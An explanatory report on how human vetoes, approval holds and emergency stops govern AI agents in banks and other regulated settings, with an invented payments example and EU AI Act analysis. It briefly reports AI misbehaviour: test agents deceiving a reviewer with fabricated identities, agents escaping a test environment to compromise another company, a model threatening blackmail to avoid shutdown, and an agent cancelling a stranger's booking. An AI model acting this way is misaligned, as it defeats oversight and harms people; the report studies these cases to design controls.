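# Human vetoes over AI agents in regulated settings: how they work and when they become bottlenecks

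## What a veto over an AI agent is, and who holds it

A human veto over an AI agent is the power of a person or body to prevent, halt or reverse something the agent does. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools to pursue a goal, without a person carrying out each one. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies now give such systems work that employees used to do, and law or internal policy often requires that someone can still step in. These vetoes vary widely. The holder may be a clerk who must approve each payment before it is made, or an authority that can order a bank to switch off the whole system.

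Researchers define "agent" slightly differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, describes agents as systems that independently take actions toward complex goals with only limited human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, has a more practical definition. It requires that a system do most of its tasks on its own, break a high-level goal into smaller ones, and have write access to a computer, which lets it change things there. Write access matters most for vetoes because a person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but a system with write access may have already changed something by mistake before anyone looks.

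Much of what banks call agentic AI still stops short of that. The Singapore bank DBS is giving about 1,500 bankers a system that drafts credit memos for them to check and refine, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The veto there takes almost no extra effort, since a draft does nothing until a banker uses it. Other agents come closer to acting themselves. At BNY, an agent can read a client's overnight email about an unsettled transfer and pull the records, according to *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) in PYMNTS, a payments trade outlet. In February 2026, Goldman Sachs was developing agents to account for trades and vet new clients, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *AI-ügynökökkel támad a Goldman Sachs* (2026). Some agents now move money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) describes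 agents that visit suppliers' websites to pay bills.

### A bank's payments agent

The bank in this example and all the figures about it are invented. The bank uses an agent to pay its own suppliers. About 600 invoices arrive each working day. The agent reads each one, matches it to a purchase order, prepares a payment and sends it.

At each step, a language model produces a request in text, and an ordinary program, which holds the password to the payment system, carries it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts systems that are already running, emphasizes this division. The model can produce any request, but nothing happens unless the program executes it, and people can stop a program by conventional means.

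Payments then sit in an outgoing batch for 30 minutes before the money leaves the bank. That half hour is the reversibility window, the time within which someone can still stop or undo an action without unacceptable loss or effort. Afterwards, the bank has to ask the recipient to return the money.

A fraudster sends an email that appears to come from a furniture supplier. It quotes a real order number, asks for €18,400 and gives a new bank account. The agent finds the order, confirms that the amounts match and prepares the payment.

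### Four forms of veto

The bank could have forbidden the action in advance with a fixed rule, such as no payment above €50,000 or no payment to an account missing from the supplier register. A person exercises judgment once, when writing the rule, and software then applies the rule to every payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises firms to build such limits into the system rather than into the prompt (the instructions the model receives), because an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt. One of its case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority.

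A fixed rule works at any hour and needs nobody's attention, but someone has to describe the harm beforehand. The register rule would catch the furniture fraud, unless a colleague had already updated the register because of the same email. The ceiling would not catch the fraud, nor would it stop an agent that splits an €80,000 invoice into two payments of €40,000, possibly for an innocent reason. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controls that operate while an agent runs, concedes that if a rule misses a class of harmful actions, auditors end up checking the system against the wrong standard.

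Under prior approval, the agent acts only after a person says yes. The bank could require this for all 600 payments, or it could let the agent run by itself until a signal, such as a changed account number, triggers an escalation. In an escalation, the system sends the proposed action to a person, called the reviewer, for a decision instead of executing or blocking it automatically. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, counts both among the common patterns. In the furniture case, a good reviewer notices the new account and refuses the payment after phoning the supplier on the number in the old contract, a check that no rule about amounts or registers could replace.

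The bank also has to decide what happens to an action if nobody approves or refuses it in time. Under default denial, the action counts as refused, and IMDA recommends this rule when the human supervisors are unreachable. If the action instead goes ahead, the requirement for prior approval has only delayed it.

Prior approval leaves gaps even with default denial. The reviewer can refuse only what the system submits, so if the agent wrongly discards an invoice as a duplicate, the reviewer never sees a request and the supplier goes unpaid. The reviewer may also approve a fraudulent payment. The catch rate of a reviewer or automated check is the share of harmful actions it stops, out of those that reach it. A reviewer who receives ten fraudulent payments and refuses eight has a catch rate of 80 percent. The rate excludes fraud that never reached the reviewer, so a bank can have a high catch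 rate and still lose a lot of money.

In supervised running, the agent acts at once while a person watches the payments on a screen and can press a button to stop it. The person seems unlikely to notice the €18,400 payment among all the others within the half hour. Supervised running is better at stopping a series of errors than at catching a single one. If the agent starts paying one supplier's invoices twice, the person may spot the pattern after a few pairs, pull back any duplicates still in the batch and prevent the rest. Where payments are instant, the person has only seconds to react, and the veto can then stop only the payments that come after the first bad one.

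At the loosest level of human involvement in IMDA's scheme, the agent completes its task without approval and people may audit its actions afterwards. Such an audit is not a veto, because it can produce a better rule for the future but cannot stop a payment that has already been made. Besanson similarly complains that organisations now often evaluate the obligations that should constrain an action only after the action is over.

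Finally, the bank can shut the whole agent down by revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into the payment system. Perez calls this a hard stop and distinguishes it from a soft stop, which removes permissions or tools. A soft stop might leave the payments agent able to read and match invoices but unable to send money. A large advantage of shutdown is that nobody needs to understand the fault first.

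Stopping the agent also halts every sound payment along with the bad ones. Suppliers wait, and staff have to do the work by hand, which they may no longer know how to do. A stop does not recover money that has already left, and it may not end the activity. Perez points out that a stop at one point can leave things running elsewhere. For example, revoking an agent's keys does not recall instructions it has already given to a second agent at another firm. Perez also warns that a sufficiently capable system could work against its own stop, and concludes that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

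### Who holds the veto

The veto holder closest to the agent is its user, here the accounts clerk who sets it to work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user has to pursue a goal with the agent while also overseeing it. The clerk knows the suppliers and might remember that the furniture firm has used the same bank for years, but also wants the invoices paid by five o'clock.

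An employee whose job is to review has less of a stake in finishing the task, but is also further from the work. This reviewer knows only what is in the request and what there is time to look up.

A compliance function, the department that checks whether the bank follows the law and its own policies, seldom handles individual payments. It can write the fixed rules, decide which payments go to a reviewer, and suspend the agent. Many firms divide these powers among several groups. In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders set the permitted uses and the escalation process, product teams build and monitor the agent, and cybersecurity teams define the security guardrails. This division seems sensible, but it doesn't specify who may switch the agent off outside working hours. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) says a bank has to establish who can intervene,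 as well as the limits of delegation and the consequences of error.

An outside regulator can act on an agent only through the firm, so its veto tends to be blunt. Perez recounts an extreme case from June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages until 1 July. The order had nothing to do with payments, but a bank whose agent ran on one of those models would have lost its agent too.

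An agent's provider may also hold a veto. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If the invented bank bought its agent from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own agent is both. A provider that hosts the service can usually cut it off, so the agent may stop without anyone at the bank deciding to stop it.

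With so many possible veto holders, the system also needs to verify who they are, because a veto that an impersonator can use is a security hole. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges when told to by a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Authority without information or time

A person with the authority to stop an agent may still be unable to use that authority effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about what is going on), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An "approve" button gives the overseer causal power but does not provide the other three.

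A reviewer with the authority to refuse a payment also needs the relevant information and enough time to act on it. Suppose the screen shows "furniture supplier, €18,400, matches order". The reviewer can refuse but has no reason to. If the screen also shows "account number changed today", the same reviewer will probably phone the supplier. But if 40 such requests are waiting ten minutes before the day's cut-off, the reviewer has 15 seconds for each, which is too short to reach a supplier. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes this last distinction, between a person's capability to act and the feasibility of intervening at that moment. Capability includes permission, skill and a correct picture of the situation. Feasibility depends on effort, how often intervention is necessary and the consequences of delay.

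One organisation can also have authority over an agent while another has the information about what it is doing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had authority over the agents throughout, but until it traced the intrusion it did not know there was anything to stop.

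Many banks probably have a milder problem. The clerk could tell that the furniture invoice looks odd but may have no power to halt the agent, while the head of compliance has that power but hears about odd invoices in a monthly report. If asked whether a human can stop the agent, a bank will nearly always say yes. It is more informative to take one payment and ask who could have stopped it, what that person would have seen, and how long they had.

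### What makes a setting regulated

In this report, a setting is regulated when an organisation owes a duty to customers, patients or citizens, answers to a supervisory body, must keep records, and faces penalties for breaches. Examples include a bank that moves money, a hospital whose agent schedules treatment, and a public body whose agent allocates housing assistance.

Gardhouse and colleagues recount that an AI agent Anthropic set up to run a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The owner could absorb the loss and treat it as a lesson. A bank has less freedom to do that when an agent's errors affect people who never agreed to the experiment. It may also have to show a banking supervisor, months later, who was able to stop a given payment and what they did about it. In some cases, the law requires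 that such a person exist.

These pressures all push toward more approvals. Each approval adds a chance to catch an error, but it also takes time and attention. If a reviewer at the invented bank needs three minutes per payment, approving all 600 takes 30 hours of work a day, or four full-time reviewers, and payments wait while they work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, sets designers the goal of meaningful oversight without a bottleneck that cancels the gains from automation, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Adding reviewers is easier than keeping them attentive. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate, and automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. The number of harmful payments that reviewers stop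 equals the number that reach them multiplied by their catch rate. Sending them more payments raises the number of harmful ones they see but may lower their catch rate, so a bank that doubles its approvals could stop fewer frauds.

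## How a veto is built into an agent's operation

A person can veto a single action because the program that carries out the language model's requests can also block a request or hold it until someone decides. If the hold is badly built, the agent may be able to change a payment after the reviewer has approved it, or an unpaid invoice may end up where nobody will look for it.

### The path of one payment

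Suppose the bank in this invented example gives its agent a mandate, a written list of what it may do and under which conditions. The agent may pay registered suppliers up to €50,000, but a person has to approve any payment to an account number that changed in the past 30 days. A colleague who believed the fraudster's email has put the furniture supplier's new account in the supplier register. At 10:02, the agent proposes to pay the supplier €18,400.

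The proposal reaches the checking program as a form with fixed fields, such as the amount, recipient, account and invoice number, so the program can compare €18,400 with €50,000 without interpreting prose. Besanson recommends checks of this kind, which normally take tens of milliseconds at most, while a call to a strong language model takes tens of seconds. Asking a second model whether the payment is acceptable would add another such delay and bring back the unpredictability that the check is meant to limit.

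The program confirms that the request comes from the registered payments agent, then applies the rules that nobody may waive. The payment passes them because the amount is below the ceiling and the account is in the register. The program then checks whether a person needs to be involved, and holds the payment because the account number changed this morning. Besanson's design also applies the rules that nobody may waive first, so reviewers don't see payments that the software would block anyway.

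The payment system receives nothing during the hold. The program stores the proposal and notifies a reviewer, who should see the old and new account numbers, the email that announced the change, and the deadline for a decision. The program should take these facts from the bank's own records rather than rely on the agent's summary, which may be wrong or misleading. SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary on agents in finance, describes safety tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions over 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and made up online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The tests caused no real-world harm, and they don't show how often a payments agent would do anything similar.

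The reviewer phones the supplier and refuses the payment at 10:14. If the supplier had confirmed the new account, the reviewer would have approved the payment, and the program would have released it.

If the agent can still edit a payment after it is approved, the bank may pay a different account from the one the reviewer approved. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that chief financial officers are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. At the invented bank, the program would compare the payment with the approved version just before sending it, and reject it if anything differed. PYMNTS also describes an emerging rule that no single party should be able to do all three of requesting, approving and executing a movement of money. This requires that the agent have no access to the user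 accounts reviewers use to approve payments.

A reviewer may also correct a payment, for example by restoring the old account number. Besanson's design sends a corrected action through the checks again, which makes sense because a person can mistype an amount too. It does not recheck an action that the reviewer approves unchanged, although any rules inside the payment tool still apply when the money goes out. Skipping the checks is probably fine after a ten-minute hold, but after a weekend a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, so the bank would want to run every check again.

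After a refusal, the agent plans its next step. In Besanson's published pseudocode, a refusal doesn't change the information the model works from or the step count, so the model could immediately propose the same payment again. A working system has to tell the model that the payment was refused and why. It should probably also reject further requests for the same invoice, or the reviewer may see the request repeatedly and eventually approve it.

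The program keeps a record as it runs. For the furniture payment, the record would show that the account-change rule applied at 10:02 and that a named reviewer refused at 10:14. Besanson also built a checker that compares such records with the written rules. For each action, it tests whether the system evaluated every applicable rule at a suitable point and responded as the rule prescribes, and whether the action can be traced to someone with the authority for it. The checker needs no access to the model, so an auditor can run it without trusting the agent's explanation of what it did.

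### While the agent waits

In Besanson's design, the agent stops at the held action, and the model proposes nothing more until a ruling arrives or time runs out. This prevents later steps from relying on a payment that never happens. But if a single run of the agent handles all 600 of the invented bank's invoices, the 12 minutes spent on the furniture payment delay every invoice behind it. If the invoices arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, about 15 more would arrive during those 12 minutes.

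The bank could run each invoice as a separate task, so that only the furniture invoice and the later steps of its task have to wait. If the agent continues as though the payment had succeeded, it may mark the invoice as settled and email the supplier that the money is on its way, and a later refusal would not correct the record or the email. The tasks also share a bank account, so a payment that the balance could cover at 10:02 may overdraw the account by the time someone approves it. The program therefore has to reserve the money during the hold or check the balance again before paying.

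Holding an action for a person is only one way to interrupt an agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. In the furniture supplier example, the system could narrow the agent's powers so that it can prepare payments to this firm but not send them. It could also modify the payment by restoring the old account, or defer it until the supplier confirms the change by post. Deferral seems useful here because the reviewer can do something else while the payment waits for confirmation, though somebody still has to ask the supplier for the letter.

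An agent's request for approval may go unanswered. In Besanson's example, an agent wants to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to ten minutes while it waits for a procurement manager, and treats silence as a refusal. Besanson derives this rule from the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, but the firm chooses the amount and the time limit. The limit sets how long the firm is willing to wait for an answer. The paper calls it a "reversibility window", which is a slightly odd name because the firm hasn't placed the order yet and has nothing to reverse.

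In the pseudocode, the agent plans again after a refusal, but a timeout ends the entire run. If the invented bank handled all its invoices in one run, a single late response from a reviewer could stop payments for the day. With one run per invoice, the timeout would stop only the furniture invoice, though someone would still have to deal with it.

Denying a payment by default when no reviewer responds in time is usually the safer error, because the money stays in the bank. But an unpaid supplier may stop delivering, and in a hospital the request that times out could be for an urgent appointment. A timeout should therefore at least alert a second person. How often requests time out depends on how many reach each reviewer, which Besanson models as a queue.

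The checking program may fail too. In Tallam's design, an action proceeds only if every applicable control returns a positive confirmation, so if the program that checks account numbers crashes, payments stop. This is the same choice as default denial and has the same drawback.

### Which rules belong where

Besanson calls the design SARC, after state, action space, reward and constraints. It classifies constraints by how strictly they bind. Hard constraints allow no violations, while soft constraints allow them with a declared penalty. For example, an agent may exceed a spending target if the system logs the excess and slows the agent down. Escalation constraints specify when a person must take over. SARC enforces these constraints at four points in the agent's operation.

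| Enforcement point | When it acts | Rules that belong there | Example at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-action gate | Before execution | Hard constraints, and escalations that depend only on the proposed action and the current situation | Block a payment above €50,000; hold a payment to a changed account |
| Action-time monitor | During execution | Hard constraints on actions that unfold over time, and soft limits on running totals | Interrupt a bulk transfer when its total passes a ceiling |
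| Post-action auditor | After an action, before the agent's next step | Soft constraints, and escalations that depend on the result | Slow the agent when the day's spending runs over target; alert a person when the balance falls by more than the payment explains |
| Escalation router | When another point flags an action | None of its own: it takes the request to the right person and returns the ruling | Send the furniture payment to a reviewer in accounts |

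In general, a check should run as soon as the information it needs is available. Software can read a payment's amount before sending it, so a hard ceiling should always be checked beforehand. The post-action auditor can prevent only later actions, because the one it examines has already happened. The invented bank is a partial exception because it holds payments in a batch for 30 minutes, during which an alert can still lead someone to withdraw one.

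A gate that checks each action separately will miss harm that arises from a combination of actions. Tallam criticises existing policy engines, the programs that decide what users may do on a company's systems, for this reason. A sequence of permitted steps may add up to something nobody authorised. For instance, an agent that has read confidential documents may need to lose its permission to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session. To catch the split €80,000 invoice, the bank's gate would need a record of earlier payments on the same invoice.

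The gate also has to cover every route to the action. If the payments agent can open a web browser and log in to the bank's payment site, it can bypass a check on its payment tool. Besanson ranks the places to put a rule from weakest to strongest: instructions in the prompt, code in the program that runs the agent (which the agent may find a way around), the tool itself, and infrastructure outside the agent.

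The SC Media commentary describes an everyday case of a missing rule. A man in Melbourne asked his personal agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check whether a user had the right to cancel other members' reservations, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and then could not undo the cancellation.

Besanson argues that penalising violations in the score an agent maximises is not a reliable substitute for a gate. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky action either earns a gain G or, with probability ε, breaks a hard rule and incurs a penalty M. The risky action's expected value is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is positive whenever ε is smaller than G/(G + M). A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 100,000, the agent scores best by taking the risk whenever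 the chance of a violation is below about 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 2,000 and the agent takes such a risk on each of 600 payments a day, it breaks the rule every three or four days on average.

Besanson claims only that such cases exist, and concedes that a reward can sometimes represent a rule. The argument also holds only if the rule is absolute. If the bank would accept one bad payment in 2,000 for the sake of speed, the agent is doing what the bank wants, and the rule should have been soft.

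### A test on simulated purchases

Besanson tested SARC on a synthetic procurement task, using 50 random seeds (different starting points for the simulated chance events). The test compared SARC with four simpler arrangements: auditing after the fact, filtering the model's output, hand-coded workflow rules, and policy-as-code, in which a general-purpose engine evaluates machine-readable rules.

With exact rules, SARC executed no hard violations. This is close to true by construction, since a gate that recognises every forbidden action and never fails will let none through, so the result mostly confirms that the design works as intended. It depends heavily on the rules being exact. Software can check whether an order exceeds €50,000 by reading one number, but nobody can write a rule that exact for whether an invoice is fraudulent.

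Besanson also introduced errors into the rules and made enforcement fail in some cases. The results were consistent with the claim that the remaining hard violations scale with these faults rather than with the number of opportunities for violations in the task. This suggests that a bank would do better to work on the accuracy and coverage of its checks than to seek assurances that the agent will rarely attempt anything forbidden.

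SARC exceeded soft limits by 89.5 percent less than policy-as-code alone. Besanson attributes the difference to a response that slows the agent down after an overage, and says it does not show an intrinsic advantage of SARC. A policy-as-code system with the same response would presumably do about as well. The finding suggests that a firm should decide what happens after a limit is passed as well as where to set it.

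The evaluation tests mechanisms under controlled assumptions, and Besanson says it does not estimate how well SARC would perform in real procurement. It also does not show whether a real reviewer would have phoned the furniture supplier. Besanson leaves adversarial attacks, other kinds of task and a trial alongside a real deployment to later work. The core of Tallam's system reaches decisions in single-digit microseconds, so the automated part of a check need not slow an agent noticeably, but Tallam has not yet evaluated the full system on a benchmark with a live agent.

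### Singapore's framework for financial agents

Financial firms and a regulator have arrived at much the same structure. On 3 July 2026, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with industry. Eight companies took part, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

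Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law firm's summary, describes four components. They share a structured record called the governance envelope, which states what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. An agent identity component first matches the proposed action to a registered agent. A controls repository holds the rules, which may come from regulation, company policy, product terms or a customer's instructions. A disposition engine compares the action with those rules and selects an outcome. An audit log records every decision, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

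The disposition engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed but flag it for review, which SAFR calls "observe". It would probably escalate the furniture payment. It would automatically execute an ordinary payment to a supplier the bank has used for years.

Marking payments "observe" could easily give a bank a false sense of security. At the invented bank, someone can stop a flagged payment only if they read the flag while the payment is still in the batch. After that, the flag is only useful for a later audit. If a bank makes instant payments and marks many of them "observe", it documents those payments well but has no way to stop them.

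The white paper also criticizes how firms escalate now, which it describes as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record (quoted in Boksic, 2026, *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*). An email doesn't stop a payment unless the system also holds the money while it waits for a reply. Boksic argues that SAFR depends on monitoring the traffic between programs, and writes for Treblle, a company that sells software for this. Treblle has a commercial interest in the argument, but one of the supporting points comes from the white paper itself, which is that an attacker who manipulates an agent may get it to give a false but consistent account of its actions. A record from outside the agent would make a false account easier to detect.

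How a firm installs SAFR affects this risk. According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can build SAFR into the agent, which then produces a governance record before each action, or place a gateway between an existing agent and other systems to intercept its requests. Because a gateway receives the actual request, it would detect that a payment goes to a new account even if the agent's own record left that out. It probably has less information about why the agent chose the payment, so a bank may want both.

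Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a legal commentary, compares the checkpoint to the four-eyes principle, which requires a second person to approve a transaction, except that here code replaces the second person. The comparison seems too generous, because a second person reviews a particular payment only when SAFR escalates it.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate what future guidance will contain. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS is separately preparing guidelines on AI risk management, which will cover agents among other uses of AI. The law firm Charltons Quantum nevertheless makes the plausible prediction that inspectors will ask about SAFR, and advises firms to assume they will, because earlier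 MAS frameworks began as voluntary guidance and later shaped its supervision.

### The emergency stop

A hold deals with one action, while an emergency stop is for when the bank no longer trusts the agent at all. The hypothetical bank might use one, for example, if it discovered at 14:00 that its agent had been sending payments to altered account numbers since the morning.

Staff begin by withdrawing the agent's credentials, which is much easier if the agent has its own. If it shares a key with the payroll system, revoking the key also stops salaries, so whoever is on duty may hesitate. Radiant Logic's *Five Eyes on Agentic AI*, a software vendor's article, quotes government guidance to give each agent its own keys and deny access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. The bank could then cut off the agent by removing its entry and leave everything else running. Tallam's design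 adds permissions that expire. If the payments agent has to renew its permission every ten minutes, it loses the power to pay soon after the bank stops renewing it, even if some system never receives the order to stop.

Revoking the agent's credentials prevents new requests but does not stop those the payment system already has. If payments arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, about 37 would be waiting in the half-hour batch. Others may be scheduled for next week. Requests may also be waiting for review, and a reviewer who has not heard about the stop could approve one at 14:05. The bank therefore has to freeze the batch, suspend scheduled payments, and cancel open requests and unused approvals. If the stop button only revokes credentials, somebody has to do the rest by hand during the emergency.

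The bank then has to reach a safe state, in which no half-finished task will cause further harm. Suppose the agent has sent a payment but not yet marked the invoice as settled. A clerk who takes over the list of open invoices will pay it again. It seems better to have an ordinary program compare the audit log with the payment records and list the unfinished invoices for staff than to let the agent tidy up before it stops. Letting the agent do it would give more time to a system the bank has just decided not to trust.

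Stopping a payments agent for a few hours is fairly safe, but when a hospital stops its scheduling agent, patients are still waiting for appointments, so the safe state has to include people who can take over the schedule immediately.

Vendors have started to sell software with built-in ways to stop an agent. In May, Fiserv, a supplier of banking software, launched an operating system for banks' agents that includes kill switches, human approval and audit trails. PYMNTS reported in August that two institutions were running it in beta. A bank that buys such a kill switch should ask what happens to payments already in a batch when the switch is used.

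### When a stop comes too late

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that stops and rollbacks can fail when an agent acts quickly, when the activity is spread over several agents, or when its actions are irreversible.

The number of bad actions before a stop is at most the agent's rate multiplied by the time people take to notice and react. If the invented bank's agent makes 75 payments an hour and staff need 20 minutes, up to 25 payments are affected, all of them still in the batch. If it works through a backlog at ten payments a second and the money moves instantly, up to 12,000 payments are affected in the same 20 minutes, and the bank can no longer pull them back. Limiting the agent's rate would help far more than a faster stop button, because most of the 20 minutes is spent noticing the problem. The slowing response in Besanson's simulation could also give people time to react.

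If the payments agent has asked a second agent to settle the foreign invoices, for example, the stop has to reach that agent too. Besanson and Tallam propose the same remedy, which is to let each agent in a chain use only the permissions that every agent above it also has. If the bank takes away the payments agent's permission to pay, the second agent can no longer pay on its behalf. This works only if the second agent's system checks the current permissions before each action, not just when it accepts the job. Engineers can require this check within one bank, but another company would have to agree to it. Tallam argues for the design's guarantees but does not formally prove them.

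Some actions can't be undone. A rollback is a new action meant to compensate for an old one, and it may need somebody else's cooperation. The invented bank can ask the fraudster's bank to return the €18,400, but the fraudster may have emptied the account. The gym agent might have apologised to the member who lost the place, but it couldn't give the place back. For actions like these, the veto has to come before execution, because an emergency stop only limits how many the agent carries out. A firm can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. The invented bank delays its batch for this reason, so every supplier gets paid half an hour later.

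## Laws that require a person able to intervene

Firms can choose to build any of these vetoes, but some laws require them. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to design and run certain AI systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that software makes without human involvement. With a few exceptions, neither law requires a person to approve each action before an agent carries it out. But the GDPR gives firms a strong reason to have people decide individual cases, and a person who merely clicks "approve" may not count as deciding.

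### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* However, the duty to allow human oversight applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk under product safety law, for example as the safety component of a medical device, or because its provider intends it for one of the eight areas in Annex III. *EU AI Act Article 26*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, lists the areas that firms encounter most often, including hiring, credit and insurance scoring, and access to essential services.

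The invented bank's payments agent seems to fall outside all eight areas, since it pays suppliers and does not assess people. If the bank also had an agent that decided which customers could borrow, that agent would be high-risk. The Act therefore requires human oversight of a €500 consumer loan but not of a €50,000 supplier payment. The oversight rules exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a misdirected supplier payment mostly costs the bank money. Other laws may still apply to the payments agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that providers face alongside the AI Act, including the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. Banks also have their own sector rules.

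An agent's class can change with its task. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, an industry guide, gives the example of an agent that summarises documents, which may be subject to few requirements under the Act until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The Act also exempts some systems in the Annex III areas if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not profile people. This might exempt an agent that collects payslips for a loan officer, but not one that grants the loan.

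General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their class depends on the provider's intended use and they can be used for almost anything. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by describing its product as meant for something else. According to their summary, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

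A deployer can also become a provider. If the invented bank buys a general office agent and sets it to assess borrowers, the bank takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to design the system for human oversight. Under the Act as the European Union amended it in July 2026, the original provider must then share technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. If the provider had specified this, the bank would have to guarantee oversight of an agent whose inner workings it may know little about.

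### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Its strength must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a more autonomous agent needs stronger oversight, but the article does not specify its form. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

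It does list five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One is to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. This is difficult with agents, whose performance Gardhouse and colleagues describe as jagged, meaning that an agent may match or exceed people at some tasks and fail badly at others. A reviewer at the invented bank who has watched the loan agent handle salaried applicants correctly for a month has learned little about how it treats the self-employed. The provider would have to test for such gaps and tell the bank about them.

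The overseers must also remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is rather weak, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or require anyone to test whether they notice errors. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but an unread warning would do little to achieve the effective oversight that the article requires.

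Next, they must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. For a credit score, that could mean a list of the factors that lowered it. An agent takes more steps to produce its output, and a mistake may have occurred several steps earlier. If the loan agent misread a payslip but calculated everything else properly, an explanation of the calculation would look fine.

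The remaining two abilities give overseers the veto. In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that only revokes an agent's credentials would probably not meet this requirement, because it can leave tasks half finished.

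A person also has to feel free to stop the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to the internal emails of a simulated company. The emails showed that managers planned to shut the model down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment doesn't show how often a deployed agent would do this, but it suggests that an agent should not have access to the private correspondence of the people who can stop it.

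These five clauses require that a person be able to intervene, not that anyone approve an action in advance. A provider can satisfy them with a button, even if nobody ever presses it. The article does not mention default denial or a time limit, so Besanson's rule that silence counts as a refusal is only one way to implement it.

Article 14 arguably requires prior approval in some cases anyway. Its wording fits systems that give recommendations, which a person can ignore. But nobody can override an irreversible action after the fact, so a hold before such actions would seem compulsory in high-risk areas.

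Article 14 seems more reasonably read as requiring some way to intervene in time than as requiring prior approval. If an agent sends out ambulances, a use that falls within Annex III, a wrong decision can cause irreversible harm, but so can the delay while a dispatcher approves each call. The Act's drafters also required approval in the article's last paragraph, so they could have required it elsewhere if they had wanted to. The way to intervene could be a hold, a delay before the action takes effect, or a dispatcher who watches the calls and can redirect an ambulance on its way.

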